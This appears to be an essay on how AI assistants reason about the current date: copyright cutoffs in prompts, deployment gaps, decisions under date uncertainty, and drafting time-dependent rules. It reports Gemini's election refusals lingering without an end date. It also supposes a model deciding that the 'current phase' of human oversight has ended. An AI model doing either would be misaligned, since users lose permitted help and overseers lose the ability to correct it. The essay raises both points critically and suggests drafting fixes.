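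The passage also quotes the launch announcement's figure that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic has since changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, so the figure may no longer hold. Unlike the events in the export-control notice, the figure has no date, so Claude can't tell how old it is.

### "First published before 1929"

The exception for old song lyrics and poems seems to be based on the 95-year term in US copyright law. Sections 304 and 305 of the Copyright Act make this the maximum for works published before 1978 and extend it to the end of the calendar year. A poem published on June 3, 1930 would reach 95 years on June 3, 2025, but stay in copyright through December 31 and enter the public domain the next day.

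So a work published in year $P$ is free from the start of year $P + 96$. In year $T$, the free works are those for which

$$P < T - 95$$

This gives a different line every year:

| Current year | Free if first published before | Works that became free that January |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1929 | Those from 1928 |
| 2025 | 1930 | Those from 1929 |
| 2026 | 1931 | Those from 1930 |
| 2027 | 1932 | Those from 1931 |

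In December 2026, anyone in the United States may print the words of "Singin' in the Rain" (1929) and "I Got Rhythm" (1930). Claude should decline to print them under its instructions, because both songs are too recent for the public-domain cutoff in its prompt. Unless Anthropic updates that cutoff, it will be three years behind in January 2027.

The year in the lyrics rule was already two years behind when Anthropic wrote it. Willison found that the rule was new in Fable 5.1, and the June prompt for Fable 5 has no similar rule. By contrast, Google's "Remember it is 2026 this year" was true when Google wrote it.

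There are good reasons to choose an early year on purpose. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over training on song lyrics. A company facing such a lawsuit might want a safety margin. A two-year margin would also cover small errors in what Claude remembers, such as dating a song to the 1930 show it came from when the sheet music appeared in 1931. A fixed year also works even when the model doesn't know the date.

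Even so, an outdated source seems more likely. The year in the prompt, 1929, is exactly the public-domain cutoff for 2024. Someone who wanted a margin would probably have picked a round number or counted back from the current cutoff. Copying the year from a 2024 article, or asking a model that assumed it was still 2024, would have produced 1929. The prompt's next paragraph, on pictures, also allows "public-domain works" without giving a year, so a literal reading lets Claude redraw a poster from 1930 but not print a poem from the same year.

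Claude should follow the line in either case, since Anthropic is free to be stricter than the law. But it shouldn't give a false reason, such as telling a user in Ohio who asks for the words of "I Got Rhythm" that the song is still in copyright in the United States. Claude can say that it doesn't reproduce lyrics from 1929 or later, and that this song's lyrics are out of copyright there and easy to find.

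### Where the 95-year rule doesn't fit

The formula covers the maximum term for published works under US law. Several kinds of work need a different calculation:

- Some newer works are already free. For works published before 1964, owners had to renew the copyright in its 28th year, and many didn't. So the formula can't show that a song from 1935 is still in copyright.
- The date of publication counts, not the date of writing. Emily Dickinson died in 1886, but hundreds of her poems first appeared in print in 1945 and may still be in copyright.
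- A translation has its own copyright. Anthropic's example of a permitted text is "the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria", which sensibly leaves out an English version from 1960.
- Sound recordings published between 1923 and 1946 get 100 years. In 2026, recordings from 1925 are free and those from 1930 are not, even when the words of the song are.
- Many other countries count from the author's death. Bertolt Brecht published the German words of "Mack the Knife" in 1928, so the prompt allows Claude to print them. Brecht died in 1956, and German copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so in Germany the text stays in copyright until December 31, 2026.

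The Brecht example shows that using the fixed year is cautious only by US standards. For a user in Berlin, it permits a text a few weeks too early.

### Using the formula without knowing the year

Suppose a developer uses Fable 5.1 through the API and supplies no date. The model's training text runs to June 2026, so the year is at least 2026, and the model can safely treat works published before 1931 as in the public domain in the United States. If the year is really 2028, the cutoff is 1933. The model will then decline to reproduce some works from 1931 and 1932 that it could have reproduced, but it won't reproduce anything still in copyright.

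In general, let $L$ be the earliest year it could be. Since $L \le T$,

$$P < L - 95 \quad\text{implies}\quad P < T - 95$$

A stated cutoff that is too late could make the model print a work too soon, while one that is too early, like the one developers reported for GPT-5.4, only makes the model more cautious.

Using the earliest possible year can even be safer than using the correct one. In 1998, Congress extended the maximum copyright term from 75 to 95 years, so works from 1923, which were due to become free in January 1999, stayed in copyright until 2019. A model that had learned the 75-year rule in 1997 and was given the correct date in 2005 would have treated works published before 1930 as free, when the real cutoff was still 1923. If it had used 1997 as the year, its cutoff would have been 1922, and it would have printed nothing in copyright.

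Using the current year assumes that Congress hasn't changed the copyright term since the model's training, which is a forecast like the one about the EU's high-risk duties. The status of works already out of copyright at the training cutoff doesn't depend on that forecast. Congress could in principle restore their copyright, as a 1994 law did for many foreign works, but most of those had lost protection because their owners missed formalities such as renewal, not because the full term had run out.

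### Rules that tighten

The shortcut works for old poems because the rule only loosens as time passes: a poem that is free this year will normally be free next year too. For a rule that tightens, the same shortcut is unsafe. Suppose a city gives taxi licences only to cars registered in the last ten calendar years, so the year of registration $R$ must satisfy

$$R \ge T - 10$$

In 2028, the oldest acceptable car is from 2018. A model that can establish only that the year is 2026 or later would set the cutoff at 2016 and approve cars up to two years too old. A safe cutoff requires the latest possible year, which the model's training data can't provide. The model should check a clock or ask for the date before approving any car.

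One birth date can matter for rules of both kinds. The user born in September 2008 gains some permissions at 18 and loses others:

| Rule | As time passes | Effect of assuming too early a date |
|---|---|---|
| Printing old poems | Loosens | Claude refuses some poems that are free |
| Buying alcohol where the minimum age is 18 | Loosens | A shop turns away a new adult |
| Child fares for those under 18 | Tightens | An adult travels at the child fare |
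| Returning a purchase within 30 days | Tightens | A shop accepts a late return |
| Ten-year limit for taxis | Tightens | The city licenses a car that is too old |

Many laws can be tightened and later loosened, or the reverse. The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models within weeks, and Alabama could lower its age of medical consent again. Claude can't safely assume either an early or a late date for such rules, so it has to find out which version is in force.

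## Estimating today's date and deciding under uncertainty

A model that has no stated date, clock or search tool can estimate the date by taking its training cutoff and adding the time that models usually spend in testing and in service. The estimate is a range spanning months or even years, so the model also needs a way to decide what to do when the outcome of a rule depends on where in that range the date falls.

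### How far past their cutoffs models run

AI companies publish most of the dates needed for this estimate. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when each Claude model left the company's API or is due to leave it, and OpenAI and Google have similar pages. The gaps in the table start at the end of the cutoff month, and the last column gives the gap halfway through the model's time in service.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Last known availability | Gap, from release to last availability | Gap at the halfway point |
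|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | March 2024 | Retired April 2026 | 6 to 32 months | 19 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | Early 2024 | Still listed June 2026 | 6 to at least 33 months | At least 19 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | Shutdown due January 2027 | 6 to 38 months | 22 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | Shutdown due December 11, 2026 | 10 to 26 months | 18 months |
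| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | November 2024 | February 2025 | Retired February 2026 | 3 to 15 months | 9 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | Shut down March 2026 | 10 to 14 months | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | Retired November 2026 | 2 to 16 months | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | Retirement due January 2027 | 3 to 17 months | 10 months |

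The median of the last column is 15 months, so a model with no date information except its cutoff should guess that today is about 15 months after that cutoff. The gap can be anywhere from 2 months, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was new, to 38 months, for GPT-4o just before its shutdown.

Eight models from three companies are a small sample, and using the halfway point assumes that each model is used equally on every day of service. Many people switch when a newer model comes out, so a typical conversation probably happens earlier in a model's life than the table suggests.

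The gap also depends on the company. The three newest Claude models in the table have halfway gaps of 9 or 10 months, and the four models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, all released in autumn 2026, have data up to June of that year. Google reused an older cutoff for longer. Its *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which reached general release in May 2026. The model was already 15 months past its cutoff at release, almost as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was when Anthropic retired it.

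Models often last longer in the API than in a company's own apps. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but developers can use it for another eleven months (OpenAI, 2026). According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4.1 from the Claude apps in January 2026 but kept it in the API until August. So the longest gaps between training and use tend to occur in the API, where Anthropic's system prompts, which include the date, don't apply.

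### The cutoff as a guess

A model's training cutoff is among the least likely dates to be today's, because the company still had to finish training the model, test it and release it. That took at least about two months for every model in the table. Yet the Stanford tests found that fine-tuned models tend to answer as if the current year were close to their cutoff.

The gap between Claude Fable 5.1's training cutoff and the current date will run from 2 months to at least 14. If people use it evenly over that year, guessing that today is the cutoff date will be 8 months too early on average, while guessing 8 months after the cutoff will miss by an average of 3 months in either direction. A model that has to infer its own cutoff should lean towards a later date still, because thin coverage of the final months can make the cutoff seem earlier than it was.

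Even a better guess can be wrong. If Fable 5.1 had used this one on September 5, 2026, four days after its release, it would have put the date at the end of February 2027. It would then have treated a user born on September 20, 2008 as an adult two weeks too early. For a decision like that, the model needs to consider the whole range of possible dates.

Only the early end of the range is firm. For most active models, Anthropic announces only the earliest possible retirement date. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed that date in October 2026 and is still active. Amazon and Google set separate schedules for the Claude models they run on their cloud services, and OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its gap would have passed 40 months.

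A model can also be in service for a very short time. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, and from December 15 it will send requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon instead, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. When a provider replaces the model behind a name, the developer's code doesn't change, so a knowledge cutoff written into the prompt may still be the old model's.

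### A clock that returns two times

Engineers have dealt with uncertain clocks before. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes a Google database that stores data in data centres around the world. If one change finishes before another starts, the database has to give the first an earlier timestamp, even if different machines handle the two changes. But the machines' clocks never agree exactly, so a machine with a slow clock could give the later change the earlier timestamp.

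Most computer clocks return a single time and give no hint of how wrong it might be. Spanner's returns an earliest and a latest time, and the real time is guaranteed to lie between them. The system can then run two tests on any time $t$, given the earliest time $E$ and the latest time $L$:

- If $t < E$, then $t$ has definitely passed.
- If $t > L$, then $t$ has definitely not arrived.

If $t$ lies between $E$ and $L$, neither test succeeds, and the system knows that it doesn't know.

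The usual margin of error for clocks in Google's data centres was 4 milliseconds either way. With that margin, Spanner labels each incoming change with the latest time it could be, 4 milliseconds after the midpoint of the clock's range. It then hides the change from users until that time has definitely passed, which takes about 8 milliseconds. Any change that starts afterwards therefore gets a later label. The delay adds little time because Spanner usually spends it copying the data to other machines.

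Google uses the same clock to schedule a change to a database's structure for a future time $t$. Reads and writes with timestamps before $t$ use the old structure, and those with later timestamps wait for the new one. A law with a start date works in much the same way. Corbett and colleagues point out that setting a change for time $t$ would be meaningless without a clock of this kind.

The uncertainty in a machine's clock grows between checks. Every 30 seconds, each machine compares its clock with several reference clocks. Between checks, the system allows for a clock drift of 200 microseconds per second, which adds up to 6 milliseconds by the next check. Similarly, a language model's uncertainty about the date grows from the time its training data ends. A reliable date in the prompt reduces that uncertainty to a day or less.

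The comparison fails at the late end of the range because Google designed its hardware so that both limits hold, whereas a model has no guaranteed latest date. A model whose training data runs to the end of June 2026 can be certain that June 1, 2026 has passed, but it can at most say that December 2, 2027, the new start date for some of the EU's high-risk duties, is unlikely to have arrived. An assistant also can't wait out a range that is years wide, so it has to narrow the range by looking up the date or asking for it.

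### From a range to a decision

The assistant can handle a rule that depends on today's date in four steps:

1. **Find the range of possible dates.** The earliest is the latest day that the model can be sure has come, such as its release date or the date of a message in the chat. For the latest, about three years after the cutoff covers nearly all the models in the table.
2. **Apply the rule across the range.** If the result is the same throughout, act on it. The assistant doesn't need to mention the date.
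3. **If the result changes, look up the date or ask for it.** A clock or a dated search result is best when the user would gain from a false date.
4. **If neither is possible, compare the expected cost of each error.** Choose the option with the lower cost and say what date you assumed.

In the second step, checking only the two ends of the date range can miss a change that is reversed within it. For example, Claude Fable 5 was available on June 11, 2026 and again on July 2, but not in between, because of the suspension. Checking the two ends is enough for an age limit, since a person who turns 18 stays 18 or older.

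For Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026, the first two steps give a range from that day to about August 2029, 38 months after its cutoff.

| Question, with no date in the prompt | Result across the range | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone born in March 2008 at least 18? | Yes throughout | Answers yes |
| Is someone born in May 2012 at least 18? | No throughout | Answers no |
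| Can I still use a 30-day return on something I bought in May 2026? | No throughout | Answers no |
| Is someone born on September 20, 2008 at least 18? | Changes on September 20, 2026 | Looks up the date or asks |
| Do the EU's high-risk duties apply to recruitment software? | Changes on December 2, 2027, if the EU keeps that date | Looks up the date and the law |

A user born in March 2008 turned 18 in March 2026, before the model's training data ended. Where the age of majority is 18, the user is an adult whatever today's date is, and a warning about the model's cutoff would only distract. In Alabama, where the age of majority is 19, the same user is a minor until March 2027, so the assistant has to find out the date.

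These steps deal only with uncertainty about the date, so in the EU row the assistant has to check the law separately.

Models may not follow the steps without help. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* warns that the model "may occasionally guess when information is missing". In the tests of elapsed time, most models missed rule violations they had the information to detect. When a rule involves only simple arithmetic, it is safer for ordinary software to compute the result and give it to the model.

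The fourth step is often unnecessary, because an assistant can often give the date on which the result changes. If someone born on September 20, 2008 asks when they can open a betting account in a country where the minimum age is 18, "from September 20, 2026" is correct whatever today's date is. The assistant needs to estimate the date only when it has to act one way or the other and can't find out more.

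### A user born on September 20, 2008

Suppose a developer has Fable 5.1 sort new accounts into adult and teen settings, using the birth date on each sign-up form. The developer forgot to supply the current date, the model has no clock, and nobody is available to answer questions. One form gives the birth date as September 20, 2008.

The user is 17 if today is before September 20, 2026, and an adult otherwise. Assume that people will use the model evenly for 18 months from its release. That is a little longer than the 14 months that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted and shorter than Claude 3 Haiku's two years. The 18 months contain 547 days, and the user is still 17 on the first 19 of them:

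$$p = \frac{19}{547} \approx 3.5\%$$

So the user is almost certainly an adult. But the two possible errors aren't equally bad. An adult with teen settings can't use some features until someone corrects the account. A 17-year-old with adult settings could see material that the developer meant to keep from minors. Suppose the developer considers that error $k$ times worse. If putting an adult in the teen group costs 1 unit, the expected costs are

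$$\text{adult settings: } pk \qquad\qquad \text{teen settings: } 1-p$$

With $k = 50$, adult settings have an expected cost of 1.74 and teen settings 0.97. The model should choose teen settings, although there is a 96.5% chance that the user is an adult. In general, caution is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

For $k = 50$, that means any chance above about 2%.

The model should record its assumption with the decision, for instance: "No current date was supplied, so I assumed the user may be under 18. The user turns 18 on September 20, 2026, so recheck on or after that date." A person or program that knows the date can then quickly correct the account.

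The estimate of 3.5% depends on the assumption about use. If use starts high and falls steadily to nothing over the same 18 months, more of it happens in September 2026, and the chance rises to almost 7%. If the model has its cutoff date but not its release date, it might start the range of possible dates on July 1 instead of September 1. This raises the chance that the user is still 17 to 13%, because the range includes two months in which nobody could have signed up. A developer who leaves out the current date can at least give the model its release date.

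If the form gives only the month, September 2008, the model can average over the 30 possible birthdays. The chance is then about 2.7%, which is still high enough to make the cautious option the better choice.

### Where the cost ratio comes from

The calculation relies on a judgement that one error is 50 times worse than the other, and reasonable people would choose different numbers. Refusing to choose a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A developer whose software gives this user adult settings is acting as if the ratio were below 28, the value at which the two choices have equal expected harm.

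The break-even ratio is also easier to discuss than an exact one. The developer only has to decide whether the error is more or less than 28 times as bad. The table shows how the answer changes with the model's time in service, if use is even:

| Time in service | Chance that the user is still 17 | Caution wins if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.2% | 18 |
| 18 months | 3.5% | 28 |
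| 24 months | 2.6% | 37 |
| 36 months | 1.7% | 57 |

With a ratio of 50, caution is the better choice for any period up to about 32 months. With a ratio of 10, it is the worse choice in every row. With a ratio of 30, the decision depends on how long the model stays in service, which nobody knows in advance. The two options then have similar expected losses, so choosing the wrong one does less harm on average.

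The ratio should depend on what is at stake. Letting a 17-year-old read a review of a violent film is a minor error, and a ratio of 5 might be too high. Helping the same person gamble with borrowed money is much worse. The company or developer should set these ratios before the model is in use, since they know their users and are responsible for the outcome. If the model picks a ratio in each conversation, two people with the same birthday could get different treatment for no good reason.

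### Questions and warnings

Under the procedure, the assistant asks a question or gives a warning only when the date could change the result. If it mentioned its uncertainty about the date in every answer, it would be tiresome, and users would soon stop reading the warnings.

If an assistant can only narrow today's date to an 18-month period, the uncertainty changes the result of an age limit of 18 only for people who turn 18 during that period. If the assistant's users were spread evenly between the ages of 13 and 73, this group would be 1.5 years of birth dates out of 60, or 2.5% of users. Real users are probably younger on average, so the share would be somewhat higher, but the assistant could still answer most of them without mentioning the date.

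The same calculation shows when the assistant should ask the user for the date. For the user born on September 20, 2008, the better guess still has an expected loss of 0.97, almost all of it from the chance of treating an adult as a teenager. Knowing the date would remove that loss, so the assistant should ask, if it can, whenever the interruption would bother the user less than being wrongly restricted, which is nearly always. For the user born in March 2008, the date couldn't change the decision, so asking would waste the user's time.

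When a warning is necessary, it should state the assumption about the date that the answer depends on, such as "I've assumed that it's still before September 20, 2026." A user who can see a calendar can correct that in a few words. A general warning such as "My information may be out of date" applies to every answer and doesn't help the user to correct anything.

### When caution does harm

A simple rule of treating the user as a minor whenever in doubt can't replace the calculation, because the restrictions themselves can hurt someone. Suppose the teen settings alert a parent when a conversation suggests that the user is in danger. This protects most 17-year-olds. But an 18-year-old who is planning to leave a violent home could be in serious trouble if the alert goes to the person they are trying to get away from. The harm of wrongly treating this adult as a minor is then more than 1 unit,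 and the ratio could easily fall below 28.

With deadlines, it may be unclear which answer is the cautious one. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer tells an assistant that a court decision arrived on March 3 and that they have 30 days to appeal. The tenant may give up a good case if the assistant wrongly says the time is up, or miss the deadline if it wrongly says there is plenty of time. The assistant can instead say that, by the tenant's account, the last day is April 2, and that they should file today if that day hasn't passed or ask the court about late appeals if it has. This advice is good on any date, so it is better than choosing whichever guess would do less harm if wrong.

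Sometimes no single action is right on every date. Suppose a tax rule requires a company to keep customer records through December 31, 2026, and a privacy rule requires it to delete them by January 31, 2027. An agent assigned to delete the records can use Spanner's test and wait until December 31 has definitely passed. But without a clock, that test might not succeed until long after January 31, so the agent should stop and report that it needs the date. If it stops with an error on January 2, the company still has four weeks to fix the problem, whereas records deleted in December may be impossible to recover.

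## How to write time-dependent rules for an assistant

The agent that had to delete customer records had two deadlines and no way to find out the date. Its developer could have prevented the problem by adding one sentence to the prompt. A rule about dates could also go in the behaviour specification that prompts build on, where an AI company sets out how its models should act in general.

### Time in OpenAI's Model Spec

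The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes rules that a model can follow only if it can tell the time. Before an agent works on its own, it and the user must agree on limits, including a "shutdown timer" after which the agent stops until someone confirms new limits. OpenAI suggests storing the deadline in a field called `latest_time`. When it is unclear whether a new message replaces an earlier instruction, the model should consider "the amount of time between messages", among other cues. OpenAI doesn't explain in either passage where the model gets the time.

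It is easy to forget to include full dates when writing example replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London on "March 15-18", and the recommended reply repeats the dates without a year and proposes to finish the bookings "within 24 hours". If the reply included the year, the user could notice if the model had assumed the wrong one. A deadline with a full date and time would also be clearer to a user who came back to the chat a week later.

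OpenAI also wants its models to comply with the law, and notes that the law may depend on where the developer and the user are. That section doesn't mention the date. Presumably OpenAI means the law on the day of the conversation, but the model may not know what day that is.

Three other rules help with dates, though OpenAI doesn't present them that way:

- An instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects that it is mistaken. A line such as "Today is February 6" that has clearly gone stale could fall under this rule.
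- The model should treat the effects of its actions as real, even if it is probably in a test. A model that took 2026 for a simulation would therefore still have to be careful about deleting records.
- The model can usually tell users its knowledge cutoff, even though the full text of its prompt is private.

OpenAI wants each model to follow only the edition of the Model Spec used in its training. This protects against a user who pastes in a fake new version with fewer restrictions, but it also keeps genuine changes from reaching older models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least four times since then, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

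In the April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction at the highest level of authority could direct a model to follow a different version of the spec. The corresponding sentence in the October version has no such exception. OpenAI can still use a system message to override "system"-level rules, such as its limits on erotica, but no message can override "root"-level rules, such as its rule against reproducing copyrighted lyrics. A company that expects to lift a restriction should put it at a level that a message can override, so that it doesn't have to retrain the model.

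Part of the October version was out of date when OpenAI published it. In one example, a user asks why the model won't write erotica. The recommended answer is that OpenAI's policies "currently prohibit" it, and that in May 2024 the company was exploring *whether* to allow it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI writes that it is exploring *how* to allow it. The example was 17 months behind, but it names the May 2024 version, so a reader can see how old the information is.

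In August 2026, OpenAI removed some outdated guidance and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". That section may well cover knowledge cutoffs, but OpenAI didn't mention them in its announcement.

### "The current phase of development"

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, lists limited knowledge of the context in which a model is deployed among the causes of unsafe behaviour. A missing date is a good example of such limited knowledge. But the overview, which contains Claude's main priorities, has no instruction about the current date or rules that have changed. Anthropic covers both in its system prompts, which don't reach developers who use the API.

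One time-dependent rule in the overview is that Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values "during the current phase of development". Askell and colleagues don't give an end date for this phase. The closest they come to an end condition is saying that oversight may be critical "while other mechanisms are developed". A model still in use in 2029 could conclude that those mechanisms now exist and that the rule no longer applies.

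Anthropic presumably doesn't want Claude to make that judgement, and it can't give an end date because nobody knows when the phase will end. It could instead name the decision that will end the phase: "This priority applies until Anthropic changes it and trains Claude on the change." A model could follow that rule without knowing the date, and no user could convince it that the phase was over.

### Three dates for one rule

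Legislators have long had standard ways to write rules that change. An effective date sets when a rule starts, and an expiry clause, or sunset clause, sets when it ends unless lawmakers renew it. Transitional provisions, such as those for China's Civil Code, determine which rule covers situations that began under the old law.

Legal informatics, the study of law as data, separates the dates further. LegalRuleML, a format for rules that software can process, distinguishes when a rule is in force, when it has effect, and which period's events it applies to, as Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, mention. These can differ by years:

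| Rule | In force | Has effect | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties for recruitment software | Since August 1, 2024 | From December 2, 2027 | Mostly systems first sold from that date |
| US $40,000 limit on deducting state and local taxes | Since July 4, 2025 | Since July 4, 2025 | The 2025 tax year, which began in January |
| China's old Contract Law | Until the end of 2020 | Still, in disputes about older events | Generally, events before 2021 |

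The US limit applied to taxes that people had paid before the law existed. Courts still apply the old Contract Law to cases years after its repeal. A single "valid from" date would misrepresent both.

An instruction may need to stay in an assistant's prompt after the dates it mentions have passed. Suppose a shop normally accepts returns for 30 days but allows 60 days for purchases made from November 15 through December 31, 2026. The developer adds the offer to the prompt in November and deletes it on January 1. On January 25, a customer asks to return a coat bought on December 20. Only 36 days have passed, so the shop owes a refund, but the assistant refuses it. The instruction should have stayed in the prompt through March 1, the last day to return a purchase made on December 31.

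A rule that everyone has forgotten about will still end if it has an expiry clause; otherwise it stays in force. A developer should therefore let a discount expire automatically, but keep a safety restriction in place until a named person lifts it.

### Checking whether a document is current

A developer could also keep a list of which documents have replaced which and have a second model check the assistant's answers against it. Shah and colleagues tested how well such models, called judges, detect answers that cite outdated documents.

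They used RFCs, the technical standards of the internet, because the publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, on how computers send email, in 2008. For each of 48 replacements, the judges saw four kinds of answer:

1. One cites the old document for a date after the replacement. This is the only wrong answer.
2. One cites the new document for the same date.
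3. One cites the old document for a date before the replacement.
4. One cites an older document from a different pair, which a newer document updates but doesn't replace.

The third kind identifies a judge that objects to every old document without comparing dates, and the fourth identifies one that objects to a document whenever a newer one on the subject exists.

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents in a pair, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In most runs they also saw a line from the record giving the cited document's status. When the record was correct, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. That isn't much of an achievement, because software that looked up the document in the record would have caught all 48.

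The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. They presented the faulty record in several ways. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong answers each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | Listed as "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
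| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer wrong answers when the record listed the old documents as "in force" than when it had no record. Gemini and Claude recognised from the texts alone that RFC 2821 was out of date, but missed this when given that record. The drop recurred when the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves overlapped.

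The judges still missed most of the wrong answers when the record read "No replacement recorded", which is a true statement about an incomplete record. The warning worked much better for three of the four judges, but with it GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 documents that had only received an update. It had done the same without a record, but had objected to none with the record and no warning. So the warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

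The judges did not comment on most of the wrong answers. In a later run, the researchers let them report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 wrong answers, while the other judges rarely or never did. Some models may therefore notice a problem but not mention it because the reply format has no place for it. Adding one takes a developer very little work.

The test used only one collection of standards, with abstracts instead of full texts. Replacement RFCs often repeat the old title and much of the old abstract, which makes them easier to recognise than, for example, a contract amendment. The researchers also tested Indian rules on rooftop solar power, but their answer key failed their own quality checks, so those results provide little evidence about law.

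For a developer, a complete record is more useful than a judge, and ordinary software can read it. If the record might have gaps, it should include the date through which somebody has checked it, such as "complete through November 30, 2026". A judge could then rely on the record for changes up to that date and read the documents for later ones. Shah and colleagues didn't test this wording, and their results with the warning suggest that some models would handle it badly.

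### Gemini's election limits

Google's limits on Gemini's election answers show what can happen to a temporary restriction with no clear end. In December 2023, Google announced that its chatbot, then called Bard, would answer fewer kinds of election question from early 2024, ahead of that year's elections. In March 2024, it confirmed in a post about India's general election that it had started introducing the limits. Gemini told users that it couldn't help with elections and political figures "right now".

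The US presidential election took place in November 2024. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that Gemini was still declining many political questions and sometimes wouldn't name the sitting president. Google had given no end date for the restrictions.

It is unclear how much of the restriction remains in December 2026. In Jeff Kaufman's examples from February 2026, Gemini named the head of the US Department of War, so by then it no longer refused every question about political figures. But the question wasn't about an election, and Google may apply different limits in different products.

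Google may never have intended the limits to end with the 2024 elections. It introduced them out of caution about accuracy, and a chatbot can be just as wrong about candidates in 2025. But neither users nor a model that had learned the restriction in training could infer whether "right now" meant until the polls closed, until the winner took office, or until Google trusted the model more.

Google could have avoided this by setting a review date and naming who decides: "These limits apply until Google's election team lifts them. The team will review them by January 31, 2025." If the team missed the review, the limits would still have continued, but everyone could have seen that the review was overdue.

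### Five drafting rules

As Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* argues, provisions in a behaviour specification should have a clear scope, so that people can usually tell whether one applies. The scope of a time-dependent rule includes the dates it covers.

Even a capable model needs such detail, because it can't use judgement to work out a date that somebody chose. It can work out why a shop extends its return period over the holidays, but not that the extension starts on November 15. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. That is a good reason to explain what a rule is for as well as stating its dates.

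**Assume that the model may lack the date and may still be in use years later.** Often the simplest solution is to have the assistant give the dates instead of a yes or no. A pharmacy's prompt could be wrong by spring:

> Poor: "Flu vaccines are free this winter."
>
> Better: "Flu vaccines are free from October 1, 2026 through March 31, 2027. Give customers these dates when they ask about the price."

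With the second wording, the assistant gives a correct answer in any month, even if nobody updates the prompt.

**Write absolute dates or formulas.** Words such as "currently", "recently", "new", "upcoming" and "right now" all depend on when someone wrote them. So does a year that moves with the calendar. A car rental company with a minimum age of 21 might write:

> Poor: "Only rent to people born before 2005."
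>
> Better: "Only rent to people who will be at least 21 on the first day of the rental."

The first version was correct on December 31, 2025, but by the end of 2026 it excludes every customer who turned 21 that year. The second never needs an update, and it works without today's date because the assistant compares the customer's birth date with the date on the booking. A fixed year can still be sensible when it errs on the safe side, as with Claude's limit on old song lyrics, but then the prompt should include a note that the year is deliberate.

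**Cover the time before, the time after, and the case where the model is unsure.** A local newspaper might want its assistant to leave election questions to the authorities during a campaign:

"Don't answer questions about candidates until the election is over" is a poor rule. A better one is: "From September 1 through November 30, 2026, send people who ask about candidates to the electoral commission's website. Outside those dates, answer their questions normally. If you don't know today's date, send them to the website."

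An election could be "over" when the polls close, when officials confirm the result, or after a second round. The last sentence sets the default, which the newspaper should choose by comparing how much harm each mistake would do.

Examples on both sides of a date may help too. In a pilot for the study of RFCs, Qwen 2.5 32B wrongly objected to 43 of 48 answers that cited an old document for a date when it was still current. After the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, including one in which a judge accepts a correct answer, it objected to only 5. The result comes from one older model, but the method is easy to try.

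**Name the source of the date that prevails.** If the clock, the chat history and the user disagree, the developer usually knows which is most reliable:

> Poor: "Check today's date before approving a refund."
>
> Better: "When deciding on a refund, use the date our server adds to each message, in the shop's time zone. Don't use a different date given by the user. If the server's date is missing, pass the request to staff."

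Under the Model Spec, instructions in a tool's output have no authority by default, but a model can still use the output as information. It can therefore get the date from a clock tool.

**Date the text and name a place to check.** An assistant that answers legal questions might have this line in its prompt:

> Poor: "The age of medical consent in Alabama is now 16."
>
> Better: "The general age of medical consent in Alabama is 16, and was 14 until September 30, 2025. We last checked this on December 5, 2026. Look for changes on the state medical board's website. If you can't, tell the user when we last checked."

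The date on a fact should be the day someone last checked it, not the day the prompt was last edited. Anthropic updated the model names in its prompt for Opus 5 but left "very recent" beside them, so an edit is weak evidence that the rest of a prompt is still true. The note should also give the previous age, because a user may ask about treatment from before the change.

A model without a clock can also use the date of the last check as the earliest possible date for today. But that date needs a label, or the model might mistake it for the current date.

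### Costs

Better wording makes rules longer. The pharmacy's line grows from 6 words to 22, so rewriting 40 similar rules would add 640 words to a prompt. The provider has to process those words in every conversation, and they may distract the model from other instructions. Developers can limit this by giving the source of the current date once, at the top of the rules. If a piece of information hardly ever changes, such as a shop's address, they can also leave out the date it was last checked.

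Someone also has to keep the rules up to date, which is easier when they contain explicit dates. A simple program can search every prompt for dates that have passed and send a list to the person responsible, but it can't detect when a rule that uses "currently" has become outdated.

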